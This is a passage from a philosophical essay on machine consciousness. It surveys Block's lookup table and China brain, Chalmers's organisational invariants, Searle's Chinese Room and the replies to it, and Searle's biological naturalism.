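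A system's physical details determine its algorithm, and the algorithm determines its function, but not the other way round. Chandaria and colleagues use this to restate the dispute about consciousness as one over the coarsest description of a system that still includes everything its consciousness depends on. For a behaviourist, the function from inputs to outputs is enough. A computational functionalist usually needs the algorithm as well, and a biological naturalist such as Searle needs details of the implementation. Marr's name for the level of the function, the "computational level", is unfortunate here because most computational functionalists don't locate the mind at that level.

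The equivalence results behind the Church-Turing thesis all concern the computational level. Turing proved that his machines compute the same functions as Church's formulas by showing how to turn a method of one kind into a method of the other with the same outputs. He did not show that the two methods are the same. Campero and colleagues illustrate this point with a borrowed example about Microsoft Word. A computer built to work directly with Church's formulas would have no loops, instructions or stored variables, so it couldn't run the ordinary version of Word. Programmers could write a version for it that did everything the ordinary one does, but that version would have to work in a radically different way.

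So even if someone proved that the function from a brain's inputs to its outputs is computable, this would show only that some program gives the same outputs as the brain for the same inputs. The program might compute them in a very different way. A simulation that follows each neuron from moment to moment preserves much more than the function.

### Block's lookup table

A program could also compute the right outputs by looking them up. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block used a machine of this kind to argue that intelligence depends on the information processing behind behaviour. Two systems could behave alike in every actual and possible situation even if only one of them is intelligent.

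In *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, Pelczar describes a version that controls a whole human body. Surgeons remove the brain and connect the body's nerves by radio to a computer, which runs an enormous Excel workbook. At each moment the computer turns the state of the sense organs into a string of characters and finds that string in the first column of the open sheet. The second column gives the signal to send to the muscles, and the third gives the number of the sheet to open next. Whoever wrote the sheets chose the entries so that the body behaves exactly as it would have with its brain.

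Nobody could build it. A network of just 300 neurons, each either firing or not, has 2<sup>300</sup> possible states, or about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup>, which is more than the usual estimates of the number of atoms in the observable universe. The network itself needs only 300 neurons and their connections, while a workbook with one sheet per state would need 2 × 10<sup>90</sup> sheets. But the workbook breaks no rule of logic, and so it can test what a view requires for a mind. Pelczar arranges the main views in order, from the least demanding to the most:

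| View | What has to match a human | Does the workbook have a mind? | Does an electronic copy of the neural network? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviourism | The body's behaviour and dispositions | Yes | Yes |
| Input-output functionalism | How the brain's outputs depend on its inputs | Yes | Yes |
| Mainstream functionalism | The brain's organisation, down to the processing in its neurons | No, or doubtful | Yes |
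| Organicism | The biology as well | No | No |

Most functionalists are in the third row. They think looking up an answer is too unlike what goes on in a brain. Putnam's 1967 definition doesn't clearly support them, though. If the workbook has one sheet for each state in a person's machine table, and random numbers wherever the table contains probabilities, the open sheet leads to the right movements and the right next sheet for every input. A machine table requires nothing else. To exclude the workbook, a functionalist has to add that a mental state has parts, and that the parts must affect one another roughly as the parts of a brain do.

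Some philosophers resist Block's conclusion. Hanoch Ben-Yami agrees in *Behaviorism and psychologism* that the machine lacks intelligence, but he attributes this to its linguistic behaviour rather than its internal processes. He compares it to a man who courts a woman by reciting poetry that somebody else whispers to him. But where a speaker's words came from seems to be a fact about the causes of his behaviour. If that counts, Block is right that more than behaviour matters. Pelczar instead accepts that the workbook has a mind. He identifies beliefs and other cognitive properties with input-output properties, and argues that the laws of nature also tie conscious experience to input-output properties. His position makes machine consciousness much easier to achieve, but it implies that a very large spreadsheet can have experiences.

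### The China brain

Mainstream functionalists avoid that result by requiring the right organisation. Block had already questioned whether organisation is enough in *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978). In the usual telling of his example, each person in China does the work of a neuron. Everyone has a radio and a few instructions about whom to signal when certain signals arrive, and some of the radios connect to an artificial body. If they all follow their instructions, the population is organised like a brain. Block doubted that it would have experiences of its own, beyond those of the people in it.

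Putnam's definition of pain includes a condition that would exclude the China brain. He specified that no creature capable of pain can be divided into parts that each have the kind of organisation that pain requires. He wanted to avoid counting a swarm of bees as one thing that feels pain, and the condition excludes a nation for the same reason. Piccinini calls the condition ad hoc. If a simple electronic switch took over each person's job in the China brain, the parts would no longer feel anything. The condition would then be satisfied, and the system might be in pain although its organisation had not changed. It is hard to see why replacing the people should make that difference.

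Speed might matter more. If a person needs a second to do what a neuron does in a millisecond, the population takes about 17 minutes to get through one second of brain activity. Campero and colleagues ask whether Block's example counts against every engineered system or only shows that the spacing and timing of the steps matter. Standard definitions of computation leave out how long each step takes, which raises the question of what happens to an experience if somebody pauses the computation halfway through and restarts it 1,000 years later. A functionalist could answer by making speed part of a mental state's role, which would exclude a slow China brain but not a fast computer.

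Block's example has some force, but it rests on an intuition that is hard to check. Somebody small enough to walk around inside a living brain would see cells exchanging chemicals, and might find it just as hard to believe that the whole brain was in pain. People know that brains are conscious from their own case, not from inspecting the organisation of neurons and finding it sufficient, and they have no such knowledge about the population of China. So the intuition doesn't refute functionalism, but a functionalist still has to give a reason for thinking that organisation is what matters.

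### Organisational invariants

Chalmers (2012), in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, tries to give one. He wrote the paper in 1993, and it contains a precise way of saying which properties a simulation shares with its target. A system's causal organisation is the pattern of interaction among its parts, ignoring what the parts are made of and how they influence one another. A property *F* is an organisational invariant if any two systems with the same causal organisation are alike with respect to it:

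$$\text{if } x \text{ and } y \text{ have the same causal organisation, then } F(x) \iff F(y).$$

Being in state A of Block's odd-and-even machine is an organisational invariant, because anything with the machine's organisation has a state that plays the role of A. A computer that simulates the machine's states and transitions actually keeps track of whether it has received an odd number of 1s. In general, a simulation that reproduces a system's causal organisation also has the system's organisationally invariant properties. Digestion is not such a property, because a system could match the pattern of interactions in a stomach without breaking down any food.

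Chalmers's argument for the sufficiency claim has two premises. The first is that a computation can specify any such pattern of causes and effects, so that a computer that implements the computation has the pattern. In a simulated brain, the stored value for one neuron has to change the values for others, as the real neuron would affect its neighbours. A printed list of the same values doesn't have the pattern, because the numbers on the page don't affect each other. The second premise is that having a mind is an organisational invariant. Chalmers defends this for consciousness by imagining the gradual replacement of a person's neurons with electronic ones.

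In *The Mind as Neural Software*, Piccinini replies with a dilemma. If causal organisation includes enough detail to determine everything a system does, it also captures the causal side of digestion and combustion, so minds are not special. If it leaves out enough to exclude digestion, there is no reason to expect it to capture everything about minds. Chalmers's answer to the first half is that a computer can share the full causal pattern of digestion and still not digest, because digestion also requires food and chemical reactions. The second half is harder to answer, because he would have to show why experience does not also require something besides the pattern.

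Harnad (2012), in *The causal topography of cognition*, compares thinking to the heat of a furnace, which a computer can simulate but not produce. He thinks people are tempted to treat thinking differently only because nobody except the thinker can observe it. That may explain the temptation, but it also weakens his own position, because a thermometer shows that a simulated furnace is cold and there is no such instrument for a simulated brain. An argument that a simulated brain would have experiences has to rest on Chalmers's replacement case or on some other reason for believing that experience follows organisation.

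### Fourteen objections sorted by level and force

Critics of computational functionalism often disagree about which level of description matters and how much their objections would prove. Campero and colleagues classify 14 objections by level, using three levels that are essentially Marr's, and by degree of force. A first-degree objection challenges computational functionalism without ruling out digital consciousness. If correct, a second-degree objection would show that digital consciousness is hard to achieve in practice, and a third-degree objection would show that it is impossible.

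| Level | Challenges the theory only | Practical obstacle | Impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs | None | Consciousness takes too much computation | Gödel's theorem; chaotic coupling of brain, body and environment |
| Algorithm | Computer architecture; physical time | Representations need a user | Analog processing |
| Physical implementation | Computation depends on what could have happened; life is fundamental; quantum properties | Biological complexity | Integrated information theory; dividing a computer in two; electromagnetic fields |

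The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines somebody dividing a computer by sliding an insulator along the middle of every wire. The computer gradually becomes two computers that run the same program, and a computational functionalist seems to have to say that one experience has become two.

Six of the objections, if sound, would show that digital consciousness is impossible. Only the two about inputs and outputs require the brain to do something that no Turing machine can compute. One version of the objection about analog processing holds that consciousness is computable but requires analog computation, and the three about physical implementation concern the computer's physical properties. If any of these four is sound, a critic can deny digital consciousness without denying the simulability claim. Campero and colleagues, who disagree among themselves about the arguments, don't want readers to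 treat the number of objections as evidence that any of them is sound.

The sorting also shows that people can use one label for several objections. Enactivists, who think that minds arise from a living organism's interactions with its environment, might mean that those interactions are uncomputable, that they involve analog computation, or that only a living system can have them. Each claim needs different evidence. Campero and colleagues leave the China brain and Searle's Chinese Room out of the table because both can be interpreted in more than one way.

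### Three conditions for computational functionalism

Chandaria and colleagues divide the implementation level into three: a system's physical causal structure, then the functions that keep an organism alive, and then its interaction with its surroundings. Behaviour and computation sit above these, making five levels in all. They regard views that locate consciousness at any of the five as varieties of functionalism. In this broad sense, many critics of computational functionalism are functionalists who want a more detailed description of the system.

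Chandaria and colleagues say that computational functionalism rests on the three claims mentioned at the start. These claims can fail separately. Block's workbook is computable in principle, but it isn't tractable, since no physical computer could hold it, and it doesn't preserve the organisation that most functionalists care about. A more faithful simulation could also be intractable. The time and memory needed to simulate a quantum system on an ordinary computer generally grow exponentially with the number of particles, so if the mind depended on delicate quantum effects across much of the brain, simulating it might be possible only on an ideal machine with unlimited time and memory.

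But computational functionalism does not seem to rest on all three. If the right computation is enough for a mind, it is enough whether or not engineers can run it on silicon in practice. The brain might even be running a computation that no Turing machine can perform. Computability and tractability bear on the separate question of whether people could build a conscious computer.

The more central claim is that the simulation preserves whatever functional organisation mental states depend on. This claim needs the further premise that mental states depend on nothing else. Someone could accept the claim and still hold that mental states also depend on the specific biological powers of neurons, for example. Searle holds such a view, and he tried to show that a system could run any program for understanding a language, with all its functional organisation, and understand nothing.

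## The Chinese Room argument

In the 1970s, Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about short stories. In a typical story, a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant, finds it burnt and storms out without paying. Readers know that he didn't eat the hamburger, although the story doesn't say so. Schank's programs could also get this right because they contained general information about restaurants. Some people concluded that a computer running one of them literally understood the story. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) argued that the computer understood nothing. He said his argument didn't depend on the details of Schank's work and would apply to "any Turing-machine simulation of human mental phenomena".

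### The man and the rule book

Searle imagines himself alone in a locked room. He knows no Chinese, and Chinese writing looks to him like meaningless squiggles. People outside give him three batches of it, along with rules in English that tell him which symbols to hand back, based only on the shapes of the symbols he receives. Without his knowing it, they call the first batch a script, the second a story, the third questions, and the symbols he hands back answers. Eventually the programmers write such good rules, and he becomes so good at following them, that nobody can tell his answers from a native speaker's. He also receives stories in English, with questions that he answers as any English speaker would. To the people outside, his answers in the two languages are equally good, but he understands only the English stories.

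As far as the Chinese is concerned, Searle has done what a computer does when it runs the program. If following the rules gives him no understanding, he argues, it gives a computer none either, because the computer has nothing that he lacks. His target is what he calls strong AI, the view that a suitably programmed computer really has a mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* summarises the reasoning roughly like this:

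1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese such that any system that runs it thereby comes to understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese.
3. So strong AI is false.

This is an argument against the sufficiency claim, applied to understanding. Searle denies only that anything could think just by running the right program. He says that machines can obviously think, because brains are machines, and he allows that people might one day build a thinking machine out of something other than neurons.

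### Syntax and semantics

Ten years later Searle, in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, restated the argument with three axioms:

1. Computer programs are formal, or syntactic.
2. Human minds have mental contents, or semantics.
3. Syntax by itself is neither constitutive of nor sufficient for semantics.

Searle concludes that programs are neither constitutive of nor sufficient for minds. A program is syntactic because its rules depend only on the shapes of symbols, such as 0 and 1, and not on what they stand for. A thought has semantics because it is about something, such as the last election. The third axiom means that meaning doesn't consist in manipulating symbols, and that manipulating them doesn't guarantee meaning. Strictly, the conclusion also requires that nothing without mental contents could be a mind, since the second axiom mentions only human minds, but few of Searle's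 critics would object to that. He adds a fourth axiom, that brains cause minds, and infers that anything else that causes a mind must have causal powers at least equal to the brain's.

Searle says the room demonstrated the third axiom. But he also says the axiom is in one sense true by definition, and when the Churchlands accused him of assuming what he had to prove, he answered that he took it to be a logical truth. If he is right, the room only illustrates the axiom and objections to the room do not weaken it; otherwise, the axiom depends on the room for support.

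Searle says it is a logical truth that syntax is not sufficient for semantics, since the same symbols can mean anything. The man in the room could treat the Chinese symbols as chess moves while someone watching through the window reads them as stock market predictions, and nothing in the symbols makes either interpretation correct. This seems right about marks on paper, but a computer running a program also has causes and effects. Chalmers made this point with a parody, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells. Recipes are syntactic, syntax is not sufficient for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe is not sufficient for making a cake.

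Searle accepts that hardware has causal powers, but he thinks supporters of strong AI can't appeal to them, because their theory makes the choice of hardware irrelevant. He says the only power symbols have as symbols is to bring about the next step of the program. A functionalist can answer that this is the power that matters, and that every computer running the program has it. So the third axiom is plausible for abstract symbols, but the two sides disagree about whether it holds for running programs.

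The Churchlands also compared the Chinese Room to a case in which somebody waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no light, and concludes that light can't consist of electromagnetic waves. The conclusion is false, because a hand moves the magnet far too slowly to produce visible light. The Churchlands suspected that the Chinese Room misleads people in the same way. Searle replied that physicists explain light by the causal powers of electromagnetic radiation, whereas formal symbols have no such powers to discover. As before, his reply is limited because it concerns symbols in the abstract.

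### From understanding to consciousness

Searle's 1980 paper is mostly about understanding and intentionality, the philosophical term for a mental state's being about something. In 1990 he asked whether a machine could have conscious thoughts, and described strong AI as the thesis that anything running the right program must have thoughts and feelings. By 2010 he was saying that the thought experiment had shown that a program is not sufficient for "consciousness or intentionality".

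The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the original argument does not directly support this later conclusion about consciousness. Someone might think that a program could produce understanding without consciousness, and a robot might be conscious in the way a dog is without understanding language. Searle connects understanding to consciousness by holding that a state with intentionality must be at least potentially conscious, a further claim that the Chinese Room argument does not support.

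Harnad (2001), in *Minds, Machines and Searle 2*, argues that the Chinese Room argument was about consciousness from the start. When the man in the room says he doesn't understand Chinese, his report is good evidence only if understanding is something he would notice. If understanding could be wholly unconscious, he might understand Chinese and sincerely deny it. Harnad doubts that this reply to Searle helps much, because he thinks talk of unconscious mental states makes sense only for something that is conscious at other times.

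In a version that avoids the problem, the man follows a program that is supposed to produce pain and reports that following it doesn't hurt. This version concerns consciousness directly, rather than through the understanding of language. But it still uses the man's report as evidence about whatever else the program may have produced, and most of the replies are objections to that inference.

### A program that a person can run

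All these versions require a man who can carry out every step of the program himself. For an ordinary program this is a safe assumption, because Turing modelled his machines on a clerk with pencil and paper. In 1948 he described a "paper machine", a set of simple written instructions for a person to follow, and he wrote one that played chess. The person following it didn't need to know the game, or even that the symbols were chess moves. Anatoly Mickevich, writing as A. Dneprov, used a similar idea in a 1961 Russian short story, in which 1,400 mathematics students in a stadium pass binary numbers to one another for four hours and learn the next day that they have translated a sentence from Portuguese.

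A person with enough time and paper can therefore run any Turing machine program. If the simulability claim is true, one such program simulates a Chinese speaker's whole brain, and the man can run it too. Because Searle accepts the claim, his argument applies to the most faithful simulation of a brain as well as to a program about restaurants.

The assumption fails for an oracle machine, whose program includes steps that no clerk could perform. Copeland concludes that the Chinese Room can't refute a functionalist who thinks the brain is an oracle machine. Such a machine's program is as formal as any other, so Searle's third axiom, if true, would apply to it too. But the room doesn't support the axiom in this case, because the man couldn't run the program and report that he still didn't understand.

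One might try to repair the argument by adding an oracle to the room, in the form of a box that takes in a string of symbols and displays a 1 or a 0. The man could then complete the program, but the box would carry out some of the steps. Searle's main answer to the most common objection also requires the man to memorise everything in the room, and he couldn't memorise the box.

### The systems reply and the virtual mind

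The objection Searle calls the systems reply is that the man is only one part of a larger system, which also includes the rule book, the scratch paper and the stores of Chinese symbols, and that the whole system understands Chinese even though the man doesn't. Searle finds it hard to believe that a person and some bits of paper could jointly understand what the person doesn't. He also changes the story so that the man memorizes the rules and symbols, does every calculation in his head, and works outdoors. Nothing in the system is now outside the man, and he still understands no Chinese, so Searle concludes that the system doesn't either.

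A defender of the systems reply can say that the man now contains two subsystems, one for each language. Searle answers that they are nothing alike, because the English subsystem knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that "squiggle-squiggle" is followed by "squoggle-squoggle". He adds that if inputs, outputs and a program in between were enough for understanding, stomachs would understand too, since they can be described as processing information. Neither answer is very convincing. Searle attributes to the Chinese subsystem only what the man knows about the symbols, and both sides agree that the man doesn't know their meaning. Functionalists also require the right program, and they have no reason to think that a stomach runs a program for Chinese unless, as Searle later argued, what a thing computes depends on an observer's interpretation.

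Other critics think that running the program creates a new mind, distinct from both the man and the physical system. Marvin Minsky, Aaron Sloman and Monica Croucher suggested this "virtual mind reply" soon after the argument appeared. Similarly, one game console can run two characters with different abilities, and neither character is identical to the console. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher David Cole defends the reply by imagining personal questions in Chinese, such as "How tall are you?" and "What did you have for breakfast?" The answers wouldn't describe Searle's height or breakfast, or express his beliefs. If the program also answered questions in Korean, and those answers described different memories and denied any knowledge of Chinese, there would seem to be two minds besides Searle's.

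Cole's examples show that if the program creates any understanding, that understanding belongs to somebody other than the man, though they don't show that the program creates any. Both sides should therefore expect the man not to understand Chinese, so his ignorance can't settle which side is right.

Penrose agrees with Searle that computation is not enough for consciousness. He finds it very implausible that carrying out an algorithm could produce a disembodied understanding with no effect on the consciousness of the person carrying it out, and most people probably agree. But experiments on patients whose brain hemispheres had been surgically disconnected suggest that one brain can perhaps support two centres of consciousness, so the idea of a second mind in one head is not absurd in general. The experiments leave open the original question of whether memorised rules could produce a second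 mind.

### Copeland's cleaner

One can reject Searle's argument without believing that anything in the room understands Chinese. In *The Curious Case of the Chinese Gym*, Copeland looks only at the argument's logic. Searle's premise is that no amount of symbol manipulation enables the man to understand Chinese, and his conclusion is that no amount enables the system to understand it. Copeland compares this to arguing that because Bill the cleaner has never sold pyjamas to Korea, the company he works for has never done so either. The company may well never have sold pyjamas to Korea, but this doesn't follow from the fact that Bill hasn't.

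The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Copeland among the defenders of the systems reply, but his objection is different. Defenders of that reply assert that the system understands, which Searle can fairly call begging the question, whereas Copeland asserts only that Searle's conclusion doesn't follow. He even accepts the conclusion for Schank's program, which he thinks understood nothing.

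The version in which the man memorises everything is valid because it adds two premises: that the system is part of the man, and that if a person can't do something, no part of that person can do it. Copeland rejects the second premise. In his counterexample, researchers imprint a program on a small area of a man's cortex without harming any of his abilities. The program proves theorems in a branch of logic. The man watches the theorems appear on a screen and can't follow them, so a part of him can do something that he can't. In a later paper, Copeland gives the more ordinary example of brain modules that solve tensor equations so that people can catch cricket balls.

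The kidnapped man sincerely denies that he can prove the theorems. Searle might reply that he can, since part of him can. But if the man's denial isn't evidence against his having the ability, then neither is the denial of the man who memorised the Chinese rules, and the argument loses its main evidence. So Copeland seems to be right that both versions of the argument fail as proofs. Searle could defend a narrower principle that covers only understanding, but he gives no argument for one.

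### Robots, other minds and other machines

Some critics concede that a computer shut in a room understands nothing, but argue that a computer controlling a robot could understand. In this "robot reply", the robot has a television camera, arms and legs, and the computer's symbols get their meaning from its interactions with the world. Searle responds that these critics have already conceded that symbol manipulation isn't enough for understanding. He then imagines the man from the room inside the robot. Some of the symbols the man receives now come from the camera, and some of those he hands out drive the motors, but he doesn't know this and understands no more than before.

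The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that Searle had tried one causal connection between symbols and the world, with a man in the middle of it, and had inferred from its failure that none could work. On theories that make meaning depend on causal connections, the symbols could be about hamburgers whether or not the man knew it. This is a reasonable answer about meaning, but it is less useful for defending the sufficiency claim, because a robot's camera and arms are not part of its program and it isn't obvious that connections to hamburgers would make anything conscious.

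Searle answered two further replies briefly. The first was that people know other minds only by behaviour, which a computer could match. Searle said he was asking what we attribute to other people when we say they understand, not how we know they do. The second was that engineers might one day build devices with whatever causal processes the mind requires. Searle did not object to this, but said it changed the subject from computation to anything that artificially produces a mind.

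### The brain simulator and the water pipes

Schank's programs worked nothing like a brain, so a critic could blame their lack of understanding on bad design. That explanation isn't available for the hypothetical program in the brain simulator reply, which reproduces the sequence of neuron firings, at every synapse, in the brain of a Chinese speaker who is hearing stories and answering questions about them. The defenders argue that anyone who denies that the computer understands the stories must also deny that the Chinese speaker does.

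Searle first remarks that this is an odd thing for supporters of strong AI to say, since he thought their whole idea was that one can understand the mind without studying the brain. He then imagines the man operating water pipes and valves instead of shuffling paper, with each connection corresponding to a synapse in the Chinese speaker's brain. When symbols arrive, the man looks up which valves to open and close in a program written in English, and after the right "firings" the Chinese answers come out of the pipes. Searle says that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. To anyone who thinks that the man and pipes understand it together, he replies that the man could in principle learn the structure of the pipes and do all the firings in his imagination.

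Nobody in this exchange doubts that a computer could simulate the brain. In 1990 Searle imagined a simulation of part of the brain accurate "down to the last synapse", and he denied that it would produce the brain's mental effects any more than simulated digestion would digest a pizza. The brain simulator reply therefore tests only the sufficiency claim. A more accurate simulation would not persuade Searle, because it would still copy only the formal structure of the neuron firings, and he thinks what matters is the brain's power to produce mental states.

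The pipes give little support to that view. In the original room, the man did all the work and could say that he understood nothing. Here, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, he only operates the pipes, so the example rests on the intuition that waterworks don't understand things. Leibniz had a similar intuition about any machine. He imagined walking into a thinking machine as if it were a mill and finding only parts that push one another. As with Block's China brain, the same intuition would count against a living brain, so it can't show that pipes differ from neurons. If the man instead does the neuron firings in his imagination, his report is relevant again, but only if we accept the principle about parts that Copeland rejects.

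Fodor later objected that a system in which a man carries out the steps isn't the same machine as the brain, because each symbol has to cause its effect directly. Searle called this perhaps the most desperate criticism of his argument. The objection has some force against the water pipes, where one valve affects the next only because a man follows a rule book. But if the valves opened and closed automatically, Searle would still say that the pipes understood nothing.

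A harder case for Searle combines the room with a living brain. A man, Otto, has a disease that disables his neurons one by one. Surgeons install an artificial neuron beside each disabled one, and Searle operates them all by radio from the Chinese Room, following a program that makes each behave exactly as the lost neuron did. If Otto understood English at the start, Searle has to say that his understanding disappeared at some point, or faded, although he still talks and behaves as before. That claim isn't contradictory, but it is much less obvious than the claim that a man with a rule book doesn't know Chinese.

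The combination reply combines these elements in a robot whose computer simulates every synapse of a human brain. Searle agrees that we would find it irresistible to credit such a robot with a mind if we knew nothing more about it, but he says we would stop once we learned that a formal program explained its behaviour. Some people might stop, but anyone who accepts the sufficiency claim would think the program explains how the robot thinks.

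Searle extended his argument to artificial neural networks, in which many simple units work at the same time. He imagined a Chinese gym, much like Block's China brain except that everyone in it speaks only English. He argued that since none of them understands Chinese, the gym doesn't either. He added that a machine working one step at a time can compute anything a parallel machine can. So the man in the room could do the network's computations alone, and if they don't make him understand Chinese, they don't make the network understand it either.

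Copeland finds the inference from part to whole even more glaringly wrong in the gym. He reconstructs the other argument as inferring that a thing lacks a property because a simulation of it does. Searle himself insists that one can't infer that a simulation has a property because the original has it. The two inferences are logically equivalent, since each is the contrapositive of the other. On Searle's own account, the brain simulator is a case where the inference fails, because the man who simulates a Chinese speaker's neurons doesn't understand Chinese but the Chinese speaker does.

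Searle can reply that he meant only that the network's computations alone don't make it understand. He then has to assume that the man and the network carry out the same computation. The equivalence of serial and parallel machines guarantees only that the man and the network can compute the same function, and most functionalists think that a mind depends on more than which function is computed.

### Harnad and the limits of the argument

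Harnad defends the argument but thinks Searle claimed too much for it. In Harnad's version, the argument targets the combined view that mental states are just states of running the right program and that they don't depend on the hardware, so every system running the program has them. Normally nobody can check whether another being has a mind, since that would require becoming the other being. But if both parts of the view are true, a person can get into the same computational state as a computer by running its program, and then notice whether the mental state is there. Harnad calls this way of checking "Searle's periscope".

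The periscope works only if the person can be the entire system, so it works only against purely computational theories, on which the mind is nothing but symbol manipulation that any hardware could carry out. It doesn't work against a system that is wholly or partly non-computational, because the person can't take over the non-computational part. A camera is such a part, which makes Searle's answer to the robot reply weaker than his original argument. Harnad's restriction is very like Copeland's point about oracle machines, which also do something that a person with a rule book can't. In an email discussion, Harnad concluded that whatever produces consciousness can't be entirely hardware-independent computation, but that Searle gives no reason why part of it couldn't be.

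Harnad admits that the argument isn't a proof, because someone could always suppose that memorising the rules creates a second conscious mind in the man's head, of which he is unaware. Harnad thinks this kind of speculation could save any theory, and that, from what we know, we can plausibly predict that no such mind would appear. But a computational functionalist doesn't invent the second mind to rescue the theory. The theory holds that running the right program is enough for a mind, so it already implied, before Searle described the room, that running the program in someone's head would create one. Harnad is entitled to find this implication incredible, and for those who share his reaction, the room is evidence against the theory. The periscope can't confirm that there is no second mind, because the man can observe only his own.

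### If the argument works, and if it doesn't

If all the replies fail, running a program is not enough for understanding, and either the version about pain or Searle's link between understanding and consciousness extends this conclusion to consciousness. The sufficiency claim would then be false, and a critic could reject the argument for machine consciousness while accepting that a computer could simulate every neuron. Conscious machines would still be possible, but something besides the program would have to make them conscious. Functionalists who require more than computation, or who think that the brain is an oracle machine, could keep their view.

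If the replies succeed, they defeat one famous objection to the sufficiency claim, but the claim still needs an argument in its favour. This is clearest with Copeland's reply that the Chinese Room argument is invalid, because an invalid argument can have a true conclusion. A critic who gave up the argument could still deny that simulated brains are conscious, for example on biological grounds. Philosophers disagree about whether the argument succeeds, though Copeland's objection seems strong enough that the argument shouldn't by itself persuade anyone who was already a computational functionalist.

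Whether the man in the room understands Chinese has no bearing on the Church-Turing thesis or the simulability claim. The argument assumes only the converse of the thesis, that a clerk can carry out whatever a Turing machine does, which nobody disputes. The man's failure to understand Chinese is no evidence that a Chinese speaker's brain does anything uncomputable, and if he did understand it, that would not show that the brain is computable.

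## Biological naturalism and the difference between simulating and duplicating

Searle also proposed his own account of consciousness, which he called biological naturalism. It treats consciousness as a biological phenomenon like digestion or photosynthesis. If he is right, even a perfect computer simulation of a brain would not produce consciousness, just as a perfect simulation of a stomach would not digest food.

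### Brains as the cause of consciousness

According to biological naturalism, brain processes cause consciousness, consciousness is a feature of the brain, and any other conscious system must have causal powers equivalent to those that produce it in brains. Searle uses thirst to illustrate the first claim. The peptide angiotensin II acts on the hypothalamus, where neurons fire in certain ways and make the animal feel thirsty. He thinks that, as far as anyone knows, specific neurons firing in specific arrangements cause every other mental event too, including thoughts about mathematical theorems.

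The second claim may seem to conflict with the first, because a cause is usually separate from its effect. Searle answered this in a 1990 letter to The New York Review of Books by comparing consciousness to the solidity of a table. The behaviour of the molecules makes the table solid, but the solidity is a feature of the table, not a separate thing. In the same way, he thought, consciousness is a higher-level physical feature of the brain, so believing in it doesn't require believing in a soul. The comparison is only partly successful, because someone who knows how a table's molecules hold together can work out that the table will resist a push, but nobody can yet work out from the firing of neurons that there will be a feeling of thirst. Searle admitted that the relevant brain processes were still largely unknown.

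The third claim is the most often misread. The biologist John Maynard Smith attributed to Searle the view that a computer would not be conscious because it consisted of transistors and not neurons. Searle wrote to the Review to reject this. He said that another system might use a different chemistry or a different medium altogether, as long as it could do what brains do, just as aeroplanes don't need feathers to fly but do need the power to overcome gravity. His *Scientific American* article of the same year made the same point with cars. To move a car as fast as a petrol engine does, an electric engine must have at least the same power output, whatever its mechanism. Searle called it "up for grabs" whether people could create thinking systems artificially. Silicon chips or vacuum tubes might do it, or it might turn out to be impossible.

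Searle thought it logically possible for a computer to give off consciousness independently of its program, the way his own computers gave off heat and a humming noise. But he considered the idea scientifically out of the question.

### Searle's three questions

Searle's *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, his 1990 presidential address to the American Philosophical Association, separates three questions that people often conflate and gives a name to the "yes" answer to each.

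| Question | Name for "yes" | Searle's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is the brain a digital computer? | Cognitivism | Only in the trivial sense in which almost everything is |
| Is the mind a computer program? | Strong AI | No |
| Can a digital computer simulate the operations of the brain? | Weak AI | Yes |

His answer to the first question depends on an argument that nothing is a computer except relative to an observer, which is separate from biological naturalism. His other two answers amount to Penrose's viewpoint B, which accepts the simulability claim and denies the sufficiency claim.

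How much did he accept, though? He interpreted the third question as asking whether there is some description of the brain under which a computer could simulate it. That is a weak requirement, since even a very crude description would meet it. He went much further in an interview with Almond (2009), who asked him about a computer that simulates a scanned human brain in as much detail as anyone likes. Searle answered that the simulation could go down to the level of neurons or of subatomic particles and it would make no difference. The computer still wouldn't be conscious. He also allowed that a machine could in principle behave exactly like a human being without any mental life. (Whether this leaves consciousness with anything to do is a further problem for him.)

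Searle's "yes" was therefore about as generous as it could be, even though the Church-Turing thesis, from which he derived it, doesn't imply it.

### Why this is compatible with computable physics

People often object to Searle that if the brain is a physical system and the laws of physics are computable, then a computer can do everything a brain does. On this view, anyone who denies that the computer could be conscious must think that the brain breaks those laws or computes something no Turing machine can.

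The flaw is in the phrase "do everything a brain does". Let *s<sub>t</sub>* be the state of a brain at one moment and *s*<sub>*t*+1</sub> its state a moment later, and let *d*(*s*) be a string of digits that describes state *s*. A perfect simulation is a program that computes a function *F* such that

$$F(d(s_t)) = d(s_{t+1}).$$

Physical processes take the brain from one state to the next, while a program simulating it takes a description of the first state to a description of the second. If this mapping, *F*, is computable, a Turing machine can produce the right description for every later moment, but the machine need not have the properties it describes. A burning candle gives off about 80 watts of heat, and a burning house several million. A laptop simulating either might give off 50 watts, all from its own circuits. Simulating a larger house fire would change the numbers in memory but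 would not heat the room by a corresponding amount.

This doesn't show that fire is uncomputable or that it breaks the laws of chemistry. The laptop and the fire obey the same laws, but they have different effects because they are different arrangements of matter. Searle can say the same about the computer and the brain. The Church-Turing thesis is about the values of functions, and being conscious is a matter of getting values right only if computational functionalism is true. For the same reason, Searle could accept even the bold physical thesis, on which a Turing machine can compute any function whose values a physical system generates. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth (2025) finds the bold thesis unconvincing but says that his own arguments against conscious computers are compatible with the modest one.

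Known physics doesn't settle the matter, since none of its equations includes a term for consciousness. Searle must hold that some physical difference between brains and computers matters for consciousness. They differ physically in many ways, so the hard part is showing that one of those differences matters.

### Hurricanes, stomachs and calculators

Searle's slogan was that simulation is not duplication, and he usually supported it by analogy. A computer simulation of digestion does not digest a pizza, and a simulation of a rainstorm does not get anyone wet. He thought people forget this in the case of the mind because of a leftover dualism, which leads them to assume that the mind is formal and abstract, and so not really part of the biological world.

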